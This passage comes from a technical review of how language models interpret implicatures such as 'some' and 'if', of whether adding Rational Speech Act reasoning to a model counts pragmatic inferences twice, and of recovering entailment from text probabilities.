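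Learning from examples of thinking doesn't always have this effect either. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-7B on the thinking texts of its R1 model, and the resulting model gave the pragmatic answer 86% of the time, compared with 41% for the pretrained original. All these comparisons are between finished checkpoints that differ in several ways, so they show when a reading changed but not why.

The Tülu-3 result is surprising if preference training makes models more pragmatic. One explanation is that how a model reads "some" is a poor measure of its general pragmatic ability. Fine-tuning OLMo-3 on thinking lowered its pragmatic readings of "some" by 36 points but raised its accuracy on indirect answers from 67% to 77%. This also helps reconcile these results with Yu and colleagues' finding, cited by Kou and colleagues, that pragmatic competence rises during fine-tuning and preference training.

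The three pretrained models differ greatly. They gave the pragmatic answer to "some" in 76%, 44% and 41% of cases, and to "or" in 75%, 31% and 7%. All learned from text by people who use these words pragmatically, so such training does not guarantee that a model will draw the inference when asked. The question format may hide part of what they learned, since pretrained models have had little training in answering questions about what speakers believe.

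### Recognising "not all" without hearing "some"

The same models look far more pragmatic on a different test. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) took 46 sentences with "some" from recorded telephone conversations. They paired each with an interpretation, such as "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax", and asked models whether the interpretation was true or false. They counted a model as recognising the implicature if it gave "true" a higher probability than "false".

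Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised the implicature in all 46 sentences, Llama 3.3 70B in 96% and GPT-5.4 in 89%. People scored 100%, though by a lenient standard. They rated how likely each interpretation was, and an item counted as recognised if its average rating was above the raters' overall average, which included many items where the speaker had taken the implicature back. They also had to try again during practice if they rated an intact implicature as unlikely.

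Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues then removed the sentence and its context, and asked the models whether the interpretation was true according to their prior knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B still chose "true" for all 46. GPT-5.2 chose it for 98%, compared with 80% when the prompt included the speaker's sentence. Recognition scores this high therefore don't show that a model inferred anything from the speaker's choice of words.

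The control can't distinguish between at least two explanations, which point to different kinds of double-counting. The models may assign a low probability to most things being true of every place or person. In that case, a modeller who multiplies the base by a prior over states would count that low probability twice. Alternatively, the models may have learned that "some" goes with "but not all", an association the control didn't remove because the interpretation still contained both phrases after the speaker's sentence was gone. Then the RSA comparison with "all" would repeat something the base has already absorbed.

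The scores also don't show how confident the models were, because 51% and 99% both count as recognition. When the researchers added a remark supporting the implicature, Qwen2.5 72B's probability rose for only one of the 46 sentences and Llama 3.3 70B's for four. This suggests that these models were already close to certain, though they may instead have ignored the remark.

The models responded more often to remarks that cancelled the implicature, such as "I think they all do that now". Any fall in probability counted as a success. Qwen3-32B succeeded on 98% of the sentences, Llama 3.3 70B on 76%, Gemma 3 12B on only 33% and Qwen3-4B on 30%. People succeeded on 100%. A base that keeps the "not all" inference after the speaker has withdrawn it is unsuitable for RSA, however strong or weak the inference was at first.

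Models did worse on implicatures that depend on the conversation. People recognised 78% of 50 examples from real telephone calls, while Llama 3.3 70B recognised 60% and GPT-5.4 recognised 44%. Qwen3-4B matched the human score, but it also accepted 58% of the interpretations without seeing the conversation. These results give some support to the idea that models absorb default inferences more fully than context-specific ones. They don't show that an RSA step would close the gap, because many of these implicatures depend on world knowledge and have no obvious list of alternatives.

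### One model, four questions

Kou and colleagues reran the recognition test on Qwen3-8B, so the same weights can be compared across several ways of asking about "some".

| Question to Qwen3-8B | Pragmatic answers without thinking | With full thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Is the interpretation "some, but not all" true? | 100% | 65% |
| Does the speaker believe "not all"? | 39% | 1% |
| Is it still open whether "not all" is true? | near 0% | about 23% |
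| Is "Some elephants are mammals" a good way to describe the facts? | 3% | little change |

The first row uses the telephone sentences, where "not all" is plausible anyway. The second and third rows use the same kind of sentence, but the pragmatic answer is "yes" in the second and "no" in the third. That change alone cut the rate of pragmatic answers from 39% to almost nothing and reversed the direction in which thinking moved it. Part of the 39% may therefore reflect a preference for saying "yes". That preference probably doesn't explain all of it, because thinking lowered the rate of pragmatic readings by 34 points in the three-way format, so the rate without thinking must have been at least 34%.

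In the last row, the model has the information that all elephants are mammals and has to judge whether "some" is acceptable. Kou and colleagues cite experiments in which between 54% and 100% of adults reject such sentences. The model rejects them far less often, so an RSA step would have plenty to add. The paper has no human figures for the second and third rows, so it is unclear whether 39% is too high or too low.

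Similar tests can also give different results for the same model. In the original study, Qwen3-8B recognised 83% of the cancelled "some" implicatures without thinking. In the rerun, it recognised 46%, rising to 94% with full thinking.

### Good, excellent and the other scales

People infer "not brilliant" from "intelligent" much less often than they infer "not all" from "some." Linguists call this variation across word pairs scalar diversity. A base that has absorbed human usage should also show stronger inferences for some words than for others.

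On scales of this kind, such as from "good" to "not excellent", Qwen3-8B drew only 5% of the inferences with thinking mode off and 10% with it on. RSA would therefore supply more of the inference for "good" than for "some". But it could easily make the inference too strong, because a single α applied to every pair would strengthen inferences that people seldom draw.

Researchers disagree about how to measure such inferences in a model. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared two methods on 60 word pairs, with 100 sentences for each pair. The direct method checks whether the model finds "The movie is good" more likely to be followed by "The movie is not excellent" than by "The movie is excellent". The other method asks the model in words what it can conclude.

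The two agreed poorly, with correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.25 and a few below zero. The three Qwen2 models scored very low by the direct method but often close to 100% when they had to choose between the two conclusions in a prompt. Under most of those prompts they also treated every pair of words alike, so they showed no scalar diversity despite their high scores. Flan-T5, an older family of models, usually showed more variation between words.

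Either method could supply the base of an RSA model, and the choice would determine whether the base looked literal or pragmatic. The direct method may measure how people phrase things rather than what they infer, because "The movie is not excellent" is longer than the sentence it is compared with and probably rarer in any context. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters in the Qwen2 family.

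Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, likewise found that prompted answers came closer to human ones than scores based on the probability of the text. Twenty people chose the intended interpretation 92% of the time. However, Kang took the two kinds of score from different models, and the models used for the text probabilities were much older. The prompt also explained what an implicature is and asked which interpretation the speaker intended. The prompted result therefore shows whether a model can find an implied meaning when told to look for one, but it is only weak evidence of how much pragmatics the model applies without that instruction.

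*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) compares a model's internal representation of a sentence like "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" with those of its "not all" and "all" versions. In four open models, the representation was rarely closer to that of the "not all" version. Wording may again explain part of this, since "some pets" and "all pets" differ by one word, while the "not all" version adds a negation.

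Cho then shifted the representations towards the pragmatic reading. Shifting every pair by the same amount produced many more pragmatic readings but erased the original differences between words. Using larger shifts for pairs on which people draw stronger inferences preserved some of the original order, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.39. Much of that structure came from the human data used to set the size of the shifts, but the models' own order must have slightly resembled the human one to produce the correlation. Adding the same amount of pragmatic reasoning to every word could therefore erase differences that a model has already learned.

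### Stronger than people on "only", weaker on "if"

Even before a rational speech act model adds pragmatic reasoning, a language model's interpretation of at least one word is more extreme than people's. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, added "even" or "only" to sentences such as "Mike can bake a cake" and asked for a rating of the person's ability from 1 to 5. The 108 participants gave average ratings of 2.07 with "even" and 4.31 with "only", while Llama 3.3 70B gave 1.41 and 5.00.

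The model gave the maximum rating on every "only" trial, across 30 sentences, four scale layouts and 20 repetitions of each. Raising the sampling temperature, which normally makes answers more varied, changed little on the items Brousse and Radpour retested. The model therefore over-strengthened without any added RSA. However, this result comes from one model and one kind of judgement, and an average over people who disagree will always look milder than one model's repeated answer.

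Many models show the opposite tendency with conditionals. When someone says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", listeners usually conclude that he won't be paid otherwise, although the literal meaning leaves open what happens if he doesn't mow it. They don't draw this kind of conclusion from "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", because the pizza is there whether or not he is hungry.

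Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave both kinds of sentence to 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. The context stated that the condition was false: the lawn had not been mown, or John was not hungry. People answered that Paul did not get the money more than 88% of the time, and that there was pizza 57% of the time.

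Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept to the literal meaning and did not reliably draw either conclusion. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B, treated every "if" as "only if", so they matched people on the lawn sentence but wrongly inferred from the pizza sentence that there was no pizza. Llama 3.3 70B gave the expected answer for 97% of sentences like the lawn one and 17% of those like the pizza one. The remaining models did not fit either pattern cleanly.

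An RSA step might supply what the twelve literal models lack. The other eight already draw the inference from "if" to "only if", both where it belongs and where it doesn't, and an RSA step would strengthen it in both cases. Morosi and colleagues found that openness, architecture and training for reasoning didn't predict how well a model did, so a modeller can't tell from a general description which kind of base they have. The team ran its tests in late 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

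### From answer rates to a base

To see what these differences would do to an RSA model, the answer rates have to become probabilities. Suppose that a model takes "some" to exclude "all" on a share p of occasions, and otherwise leaves the two states equally likely. The probability it gives to "all passed" after hearing "some" is then

$$x = \frac{1-p}{2}$$

We can substitute this x into the earlier rule for one round of RSA in the exam example. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B's answers to the 300 questions about "some".

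| Thinking | Pragmatic answers | Base's probability of "not all" | After RSA, α = 1 | After RSA, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 38.8% | 69% | 81% | 99.1% |
| Cut after 128 tokens | 52.0% | 76% | 84% | 99.7% |
| Full | 1.1% | 51% | 75% | 95% |

With full thinking, the base is close enough to literal that RSA gives almost the intended result. Long thinking may therefore be a way to get a literal base. With thinking off, the same model gives a probability of "not all" that is 6 points above the intended 75% when α is 1. When α is 4, the odds of "not all" are about 115 to 1 instead of 17 to 1.

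The conversion is only illustrative. It assumes the model switches between two clear readings, when it may hold an intermediate degree of belief. The 300 questions are also more varied than the exam example. Some contain negations, and some start from "all" and ask whether the speaker thinks "some" is false. Thinking can affect these types in opposite directions. In Qwen3.8-27B, it lowered the pragmatic reading by 60 points when both sentences were negated, but raised it by 56 when only the first was.

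A modeller therefore needs to measure x for the words, prompt and thinking setting that the finished system will use. Asking the model again without the speaker's sentence would show how much of the result comes from the model's prior. Asking it about a speaker who has checked only some of the cases would show whether the inference depends on what the speaker knows. A score for "some" still can't be used for "or", "good" or "if".

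## Experiments that add explicit reasoning to a language model

Experiments that add RSA reasoning to a language model have had mixed results. The reasoning helped models choose clearer clues in a word game, but it didn't make them more accurate at guessing what a clue meant. It helped more when models had to interpret exaggerated prices, which they had taken too literally. None of these experiments measures double-counting directly. Many score whether a model finds the right answer, but over-strengthening can make the model overconfident without changing its answer.

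### The model as literal listener

In the party game Wavelength, the speaker sees a target number on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and gives a short clue. The listener then guesses the number. For a target of 70 on the hot-to-cold scale, one clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) built 100 such problems, collected 40 human guesses for each, and gave the problems to thirteen language models.

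The study put the model directly in the place of L0. If P_LM(s | u) is the probability that the model gives to number s after clue u, then

$$L_0(s \mid u) = P_{LM}(s \mid u)$$

S1 and L1 follow the standard formulas, with the same prior for every number, no utterance costs, and α set to 1. The model also wrote the alternatives, one clue for each number it could guess.

Adding RSA reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy, whether the model answered immediately or wrote out some reasoning first. The largest models were already about as accurate as people, but that can't fully explain the result, because the smaller ones had plenty of room to improve. The smallest Llama model was still about 22 points off after RSA.

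The reasoning did change the models' confidence. Their distributions were narrower than people's, and RSA almost always widened them, whereas over-strengthening would have narrowed them further. For models that answered immediately, RSA also brought the distribution closer to the human one.

### Near-copies among the alternatives

The RSA formulas can produce this widening by themselves. Suppose that after "early winter" the model assigns 80% probability to 70 and 10% each to 65 and 75, and that the clue it wrote for each number produces the same distribution centered on that number. The clue for 70 then means the same as "early winter", so a speaker with 70 in mind has two equally good clues and uses each half the time. This lowers L1's probability for 70 to 71%, whereas it would stay at 80% without the duplicate clue.

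In at least one case, RSA made a model less confident about an extreme value. *On the Same Wavelength?* suggests this happened because other generated clues also pointed to extreme values.

Copies have the same effect on "some". Suppose the speaker in the exam example can choose "all" or any of k equivalent wordings, such as "some students passed" and "some of the students passed". If the base gives "all passed" a probability of x after each wording, and α is 1, L1's odds of "not all" are

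$$1 + \frac{1}{kx}$$

| Wordings of "some" | L1 from a literal base (50%) | L1 from a pragmatic base (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% |
| 2 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 58% | 64% |

With two wordings, RSA leaves the pragmatic base's result unchanged, because the extra wording cancels the increase from applying the inference a second time. A finding that RSA changed little, or even weakened the inference, therefore doesn't show that the base was literal.

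### What the Wavelength checks rule out

*On the Same Wavelength?* tests whether poor alternatives explain the lack of improvement. The researchers gave each listener alternative clues written by a different model of the same family. Qwen3-32B's average error was 11.0 points with its own alternatives, 11.3 with those of the 4-billion-parameter version and 10.8 with those of the 8-billion-parameter one. The 4-billion-parameter version's error fell only from 17.5 to 17.0 with Qwen3-32B's alternatives. So the quality of the model writing the alternatives mattered little. But every model used the same method, writing one alternative per number, so swapping them would not have removed the near-copies.

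The paper favours the explanation that the models' distributions were too concentrated for RSA to reshape. If L0 gives 99% probability to one number, comparing clues will rarely shift much of that probability. The measurements fit this account, but no experiment varied the concentration while keeping everything else the same. The concentration itself could come from general overconfidence or from the model having already drawn the pragmatic inference.

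The paper also suggests that the models were already doing RSA-style reasoning, so the added round would repeat it. It cites as evidence that models often compared the clue with others when they wrote out their reasoning. The printed example fits this description only loosely. Qwen3-32B places "soup" on a scale from snack to meal, mentions chips and fruit as typical snacks, and settles on 60, but its reasoning doesn't address why the speaker chose "soup" over another clue. The paper also acknowledges that written reasoning can't show what happens when a model answers immediately. Double-counting remains a possible explanation, but there is little direct evidence for or against it.

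The paper also tried a second listener, which multiplies the model's probabilities in its two roles:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto L_0(s \mid u)\, S_0(u \mid s)$$

Here S0(u | s) is the probability that the model, as speaker, gives clue u for number s. If the two roles agreed perfectly, Bayes' rule would make S0(u | s) proportional to L0(s | u), since every number has the same prior. The product would then be the square of the original distribution, and 80% would become 97%. This is a clear case of double-counting, yet the second listener performed about as well as the first.

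Double-counting could easily have left the accuracy score unchanged, because the score uses only the mean of the distribution, and squaring a symmetrical distribution doesn't change its mean. The comparison with human distributions is more sensitive, but it showed no clear harm either, possibly because the paper adjusted S0 for clue length. For a two-token clue, this normally means taking a square root, which would make the double-counting only partial.

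### The model as speaker

RSA was more successful when the model had to give the clues. The model wrote 32 candidate clues, and the program chose among them with

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto S_0(u \mid s)\, L_0(s \mid u)$$

*On the Same Wavelength?* calls this a version of "inverse RSA" because the method starts from a trained speaker instead of a literal listener. The method has the same form as Andreas and Klein's weighted product, with equal weights. The table shows the average error of three sets of guessers on clues from Qwen3-32B and from people.

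| Who guessed | Direct clue | Direct clue with RSA | Clue after written reasoning | The same with RSA | Human clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 8.5 |

For example, on a scale from short to long with a target of 60, the direct clue was "jeans", which people placed at 84 on average. With RSA, the clue was "novella", which they placed at 49.

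With Qwen3-32B as the guesser, RSA appeared to make the model better than people at giving clues. This advantage did not appear with human guessers, whose error fell by only 3.6 points, compared with 6.7 for Qwen3-32B. Some of the chosen clues evidently worked better for the model than for people. Hu and colleagues suspected a similar problem when their RSA speaker preferred "blue" to "gray".

Listeners also helped select the human clues. For each problem, five participants and the researchers wrote one clue each, and the study kept the clue that produced the best guesses from 15 people. The human result of 9.0 is therefore probably better than an average person would achieve alone.

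Reweighting by a listener should help if a model judges language better than it produces it. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found this imbalance in many models on three pragmatic tasks. Mistral-7B and LLaMA-8B were very inaccurate as speakers but moderately accurate as listeners. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower as a listener than as a speaker on one task, mainly because it rarely gave its judgements in the required format.

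The better clues don't rule out double-counting. If the trained speaker already favoured clues that a listener would understand, the reweighting raised the exponent on the listener from α to α + 1. In a game that rewards clear clues, a higher exponent can help regardless of how pragmatic the base was. The study didn't measure how closely the chosen clues resembled the ones people write, a comparison that would reveal too high an exponent.

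### Exaggerated prices

When someone says that their new kettle cost $10,000, people conclude that it was expensive but not that it cost $10,000. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and three language models from 2024 interpret such remarks.

Ordinary RSA can't explain the exaggeration, because L0 rules out every price except the stated one. An extended version by Kao and colleagues adds the speaker's attitude to the price, a, and the speaker's goal, g, which may be to convey the price, the attitude or both:

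$$S_1(u \mid s,a,g) \propto e^{-c(u)} \sum_{g(s',a')=g(s,a)} L_0(s',a' \mid u)$$

$$L_1(s,a \mid u) \propto P(s)\,P(a \mid s) \sum_g P(g)\, S_1(u \mid s,a,g)$$

The first sum covers every combination of price and attitude that is equivalent for the speaker's goal. If the goal is only to convey annoyance, "$10,000" works well for a $500 kettle, because L0 assigns a high probability to annoyance when the price is $10,000. L1 assigns a low prior probability to a kettle costing that much, so it assigns a high probability to the speaker exaggerating.

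The language models supplied different parts of this calculation. The table gives the correlation of each version with people's judgements.

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model prompted directly | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Prompt with a worked example of RSA reasoning | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Prompt with a worked example about typical prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
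| RSA with the model's priors and speaker ratings | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| RSA with the model's priors and hand-written meanings | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |

When prompted directly, the models mostly interpreted prices too literally. Their estimates of what kettles, watches and laptops cost were roughly right, but they didn't use these estimates as people do. RSA supplied an inference that the models largely lacked, so there was little to count twice. Newer models may differ.

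The lower correlations with speaker ratings look more like double-counting. In that version, the language model rates how likely a speaker with a given price, attitude and goal is to say each sentence. Those ratings may already reflect which prices are plausible and how listeners interpret exaggerations. L1 then applies its own prior and reasoning about goals.

However, the language model here replaces S1 instead of serving as the L0 beneath it. L1 is meant to reason about a pragmatic speaker, so accurate ratings would not cause double-counting. The ratings were also probably noisy. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked the models for each rating as a number between 0 and 1. When the models judged prices this way, GPT-4o-mini gave inflated values to some combinations and Gemini mostly used the two ends of the scale. Such errors would lower the correlation even without double-counting. Comparing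 the ratings with how often people say each sentence would help separate the two explanations.

The correlations above 0.9 also came partly from fitting two numbers to the human data: the cost of saying a precise price, and λ, the strength of a power transformation that flattens RSA's predictions. The best values of λ for the three models were close to 0.4, which turns a 90% to 10% split into about 71% to 29%. The transformation was meant to allow for people's reluctance to use the ends of a rating scale. But it would flatten an over-strengthened prediction just as well, so the good fit doesn't show that RSA's own probabilities had the right strength.

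The prompting results are weak evidence for the recursion. All three models improved more with a worked example about typical prices than with a fuller example that also covered the speaker's goals. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the question in the fuller example, as printed, is whether a toaster was expensive, while the questions in the shorter example and the test are about price. Still, the information about typical prices may account for much of the improvement.

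### Irony and the prior

The prior also mattered in *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025), a study of irony. In one of its stories, a pupil does badly in an exam and a teacher remarks, "This one is really sharp." The model chooses among four meanings, including "the student is smart" and "the student is not very clever". The test had 25 ironic stories and 25 in which the speaker was sincere.

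Mistral-7B-Instruct served as L0, and a Llama model wrote 50 alternative remarks for each story. With c for the story, m for the meaning and α at 1, the listener was

$$L_1(m \mid c,u) \propto P(m \mid c)\, \frac{L_0(m \mid c,u)\, P(u \mid c)}{\sum_{u'} L_0(m \mid c,u')\, P(u' \mid c)}$$

Adding RSA reasoning raised the average probability of the correct meaning from 0.73 to 0.76. When the researchers replaced the prior over meanings, P(m | c), with a uniform one, that probability fell to 0.44. They concluded that most of the gain came from the prior rather than the RSA reasoning.

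The second figure probably makes the reasoning look worse than it was. Mistral had the story in its prompt, so L0 already included the expectation that a pupil who failed isn't clever. That expectation cancels in S1, as the prior did in the exam example, and a uniform prior doesn't restore it. Some of the difference between 0.44 and 0.76 therefore comes only from restoring what S1 had removed. The rise from 0.73 to 0.76 is a fairer measure of what the whole procedure added, and it is small for a test of 50 stories.

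The alternatives had the same weakness as in Wavelength. The Llama model often wrote plain statements of the intended meaning, such as "Her scores were well below average." A speaker who thinks the pupil isn't clever then has many ways to say so, so the ironic remark gets only a small share of the probability. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that the update spread the probability over more meanings when it should have concentrated it on fewer.

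Their own method, (RSA)², adds a variable r for whether the speaker is being literal or ironic:

$$L_1(m \mid c,u) = \sum_r P(r \mid c,u)\, L_1(m \mid c,u,r)$$

The best version used only the reading that the model rated more likely. L0 then gave the correct meaning a probability of 0.85 and L1 gave it 0.84, so recursion no longer helped. Recognising irony also made the method worse on the sincere stories, where L0's probability for the correct meaning was 0.77, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary model.

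### Choosing among programs

A request for code can also be ambiguous. *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025) treats the instruction as the utterance and ten programs written by a model as its possible meanings. The model also writes an instruction describing what each program does, and these instructions serve as the alternatives to the original, I₀.

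The study's plain version of RSA uses the model's probability of program c given instruction I as L0, and uses the same probability given I₀ as the prior for L1. That "prior" already takes the instruction into account. Substituting S1 into L1 gives

$$L_1(c \mid I_0) \propto \frac{L_0(c \mid I_0)^2}{\sum_j L_0(c \mid I_j)}$$

The square counts the original instruction twice, which partly offsets the denominator's penalty on generic programs that fit many descriptions. Suppose a generic program has a probability of 0.5 under I₀ and probabilities that sum to 2.0 across all the instructions, while a more specific program has 0.3 and 0.9. Counting the instruction once favours the specific program by 0.33 to 0.25, but counting it twice favours the generic one by 0.125 to 0.100, which restores the model's original ranking.

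The plain version stayed close to that ranking. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct on two sets of programming problems.

| Problems and model | Original ranking | Plain RSA | CodeRSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Llama-3-8B | 40.2% | 42.6% | 47.8% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9% | 50.4% | 59.9% |
| MBPP+, Llama-3-8B | 40.3% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| MBPP+, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

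Cao and colleagues blame other features of the plain version. Many of the generated instructions are paraphrases of one another, so they add to the denominator without adding real alternatives. Because the model wrote all ten programs in response to I₀, they all tend to have high probabilities given I₀, which makes them harder to tell apart. The squared term is another possible cause, which they didn't test separately.

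Their own method, CodeRSA, compares two programs at a time:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \log\frac{P(c_i \mid I_0)}{P(c_i \mid I_j)} - \log\frac{P(c_j \mid I_0)}{P(c_j \mid I_i)}$$

Program i wins if this is positive, which means that the original instruction favours it over its rival once the program has also been compared with the rival's description. CodeRSA puts the share of comparisons a program wins and its average log-probability under all the instructions on the same scale, then adds them.

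One task was to multiply the first even and first odd numbers in a list. The original ranking chose a generic program that only multiplied two inputs. CodeRSA chose a correct program, which won all nine of its comparisons, while the generic program won four.

CodeRSA had the best average in 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem set, but its gains don't show that another round of RSA helps. Averaged over all 12, the original ranking was right 49.5% of the time, the pairwise comparisons alone 49.8%, and the average log-probability alone 47.0%, the same as a random choice. The comparisons and log-probability together reached 55.0%. Cao and colleagues call the method a practical approximation to pragmatic reasoning, and it differs considerably from the RSA formulas. All four models also date from 2024. The researchers mention earlier work in which RSA helped generate regular expressions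 (patterns for searching text) but not spreadsheet formulas.

### A test that could detect double-counting

A decisive experiment would use two bases, one literal and one taken from a language model's ordinary interpretations. It would run each with and without a round of RSA, and compare all four results with human judgements of the same sentences. With α at 1, and a language model that has fully absorbed the inference, the predictions for "not all" in the exam example are:

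| Base | Without RSA | With one round of RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 50% | 75% |
| Language model | 75% | 83% |

If people's answers average 75%, adding RSA should make the literal base fit them better and the language model fit them worse. If RSA improves both fits, the language model's predictions probably had not already included the inference. About 200 independent yes-or-no answers would usually be enough to tell 75% from 83%.

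The experiment should compare probabilities, because neither accuracy nor correlation would reveal the error. A model that is 8 points too confident on every item still correlates perfectly with people. Both bases should use the same alternatives, without near-copies. The researchers should fix α before they see the results, because a lower α for the language model could hide the double-counting. The items should also include context-specific inferences, such as the one about the apple pie, because the base is less likely to have absorbed them.

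The literal base is the hardest part to obtain, and telling a model to be literal may not be enough to produce it. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues told Mistral to assume that speakers meant exactly what they said, it gave the literal meaning a probability of only 0.47 in the ironic stories.

In *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025) compared hand-written rules for which answers are true with judgements by GPT-4o-mini, keeping the recursion in both cases. In one of their scenarios, a customer asks for iced tea in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. Across such scenarios, 52% of people's answers offered the closest substitute, here the iced coffee. The versions that used GPT-4o-mini only to judge which answers are true tended to match people's answers slightly less well than the hand-written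 version. The study didn't test either base without recursion, so it can't show whether the recursion repeated pragmatic reasoning already present in GPT-4o-mini's judgements.

It also found that GPT-4o-mini was better at suggesting alternatives than at judging literal truth. Tsvilodub and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 using a wider range of tasks. Their systems were often accurate overall even when some of the model's individual judgements were poor, which is another reason to check the literal base separately.

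The closest experiment to the full comparison doesn't involve a language model. In *(RSA)²*, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also modelled how people interpret remarks such as "the weather is amazing" during a blizzard. Recursion reduced the average difference between the model's probabilities and people's from 0.238 to 0.128 with a literal base, but only from 0.165 to 0.123 with a base that already allowed for irony. A smaller improvement is expected when the base already captures some of what recursion adds, but recursion still improved the fit. However, the second base was a small neural network trained to make L1, not L0, match people's choices, which favoured the version with recursion.

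None of these experiments fills all four cells with a language model as one of the bases.

| Experiment | Compares a literal base with a language model's | With and without RSA | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength, guessing | no | yes | accuracy and human distributions |
| Exaggerated prices | no, the model never serves as L0 | yes | correlation with people |
| Ironic stories | no | yes | probability of the intended meaning |
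| Choosing programs | no | yes | correct programs |
| Café questions | yes | no | human distributions |
| Ironic weather remarks | no, neither base is a language model | yes | human distributions |

The Wavelength data already include 40 human guesses for each clue, but they would be difficult to extend in this way. A literal base would need to specify for which numbers on the hot-to-cold scale "early winter" is true, and the phrase has no obvious literal meaning on that scale. Words such as "some" and "all" suit the test better because researchers can write down when they are true.

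## Recovering entailment from the probabilities of text

For phrases such as "early winter", a literal base would have to come from what people write, and people write pragmatically. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) argued that literal meaning can in principle be recovered from such text, because a text's probability depends partly on what its sentences literally mean. They derived a test that uses only the probabilities of texts to tell whether one sentence entails another. Two years later, Merrill and a partly different team tried the test on real language models. It detected entailment, but mostly with the opposite sign to the one predicted.

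### Authors who choose true sentences at random

The simplest version of the argument assumes authors who are truthful but have no strategy. An author knows the state s and writes one sentence after another, each time choosing at random among the sentences that are true in s. An end mark, written \$, is also one of the options, and the text stops when the author picks it. Let n(s) be the number of options in state s. The probabilities that a text opens with x followed by y, and with x followed by x again, are

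$$p(xy)=\sum_s P(s)\,\frac{T(x,s)\,T(y,s)}{n(s)^2}, \qquad p(xx)=\sum_s P(s)\,\frac{T(x,s)}{n(s)^2}$$

T and P are the truth table and the prior from the RSA formulas. The two sums have the same terms, except that the first loses every state in which x is true and y is false. If every state has some probability, the sums are equal only when there is no such state, which is the definition of entailment:

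$$x \text{ entails } y \iff p(xy) = p(xx)$$

In the exam example, these authors open one text in 18 with "all, some" and one in 18 with "all, all", so "all" entails "some". They also open one in 18 with "some, all", but more than three times as many with "some, some", so "some" doesn't entail "all".

### Authors who avoid redundancy

Real authors try to be informative. The second version of the argument therefore assumes a Gricean speaker, who trades the information a sentence conveys against the cost of writing it. After writing x, this author continues with y with probability

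$$S(y \mid x, s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\ln \ell(s \mid xy) - \ln \ell(s \mid x)] - c(y)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the listener the author has in mind, and the square brackets contain the information y adds for that listener. If ℓ is a literal listener, this is the pragmatic speaker S1, extended from single sentences to whole texts.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with an author who has just written "I have two cats". A Gricean speaker is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first sentence, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing to it. "One is orange" is more likely because it is consistent with the first sentence and adds new information.

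If x entails y, adding y tells the listener nothing. Ending the text tells the listener nothing either, so the author's choice between the two depends only on their costs. We can't observe those costs, but writing y twice is also redundant, so it gives us the same comparison with the same costs. This leads to the test:

$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

"I have a cat" should therefore follow "I have two cats" as often as it follows itself, relative to how often the text stops after the first sentence. The rationality parameter α and the cost function both cancel in this comparison, which is an advantage because nobody knows the value of α.

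The exam example can illustrate the test if we add a third state, in which nobody passed. Without that state, "some" is true in every state and carries no information. The three states are equally likely, α is 1, nothing has a cost, and the author can write "some passed", "all passed" or "not all passed", or stop.

| First sentence | Second sentence | How often it follows, relative to stopping | Ratio when the second sentence repeats itself | Entailed? |
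|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | some | 1 | 1 | yes |
| some | all | 0.84 | 1 | no |
| some | not all | 1.16 | 1 | no |

Because these authors write pragmatically, the probability that not everyone passed is 58% when a text opens with "some", compared with 50% from the literal meaning alone. A language model trained on their texts would learn that difference, but the ratios would still show that "some" doesn't entail "not all".

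This depends on which listener writers have in mind. If they expect readers to infer "not all" from "some" with certainty, adding "not all" would convey nothing, and the test would misclassify the implicature as an entailment. Merrill and colleagues exclude this case by defining a listener who learns nothing from a second sentence only if the first one entails it.

### A gap in the proof

Merrill and colleagues acknowledged in a later erratum that the test for Gricean speakers also has false positives. If the two ratios are equal, either x entails y or y nearly contradicts x.

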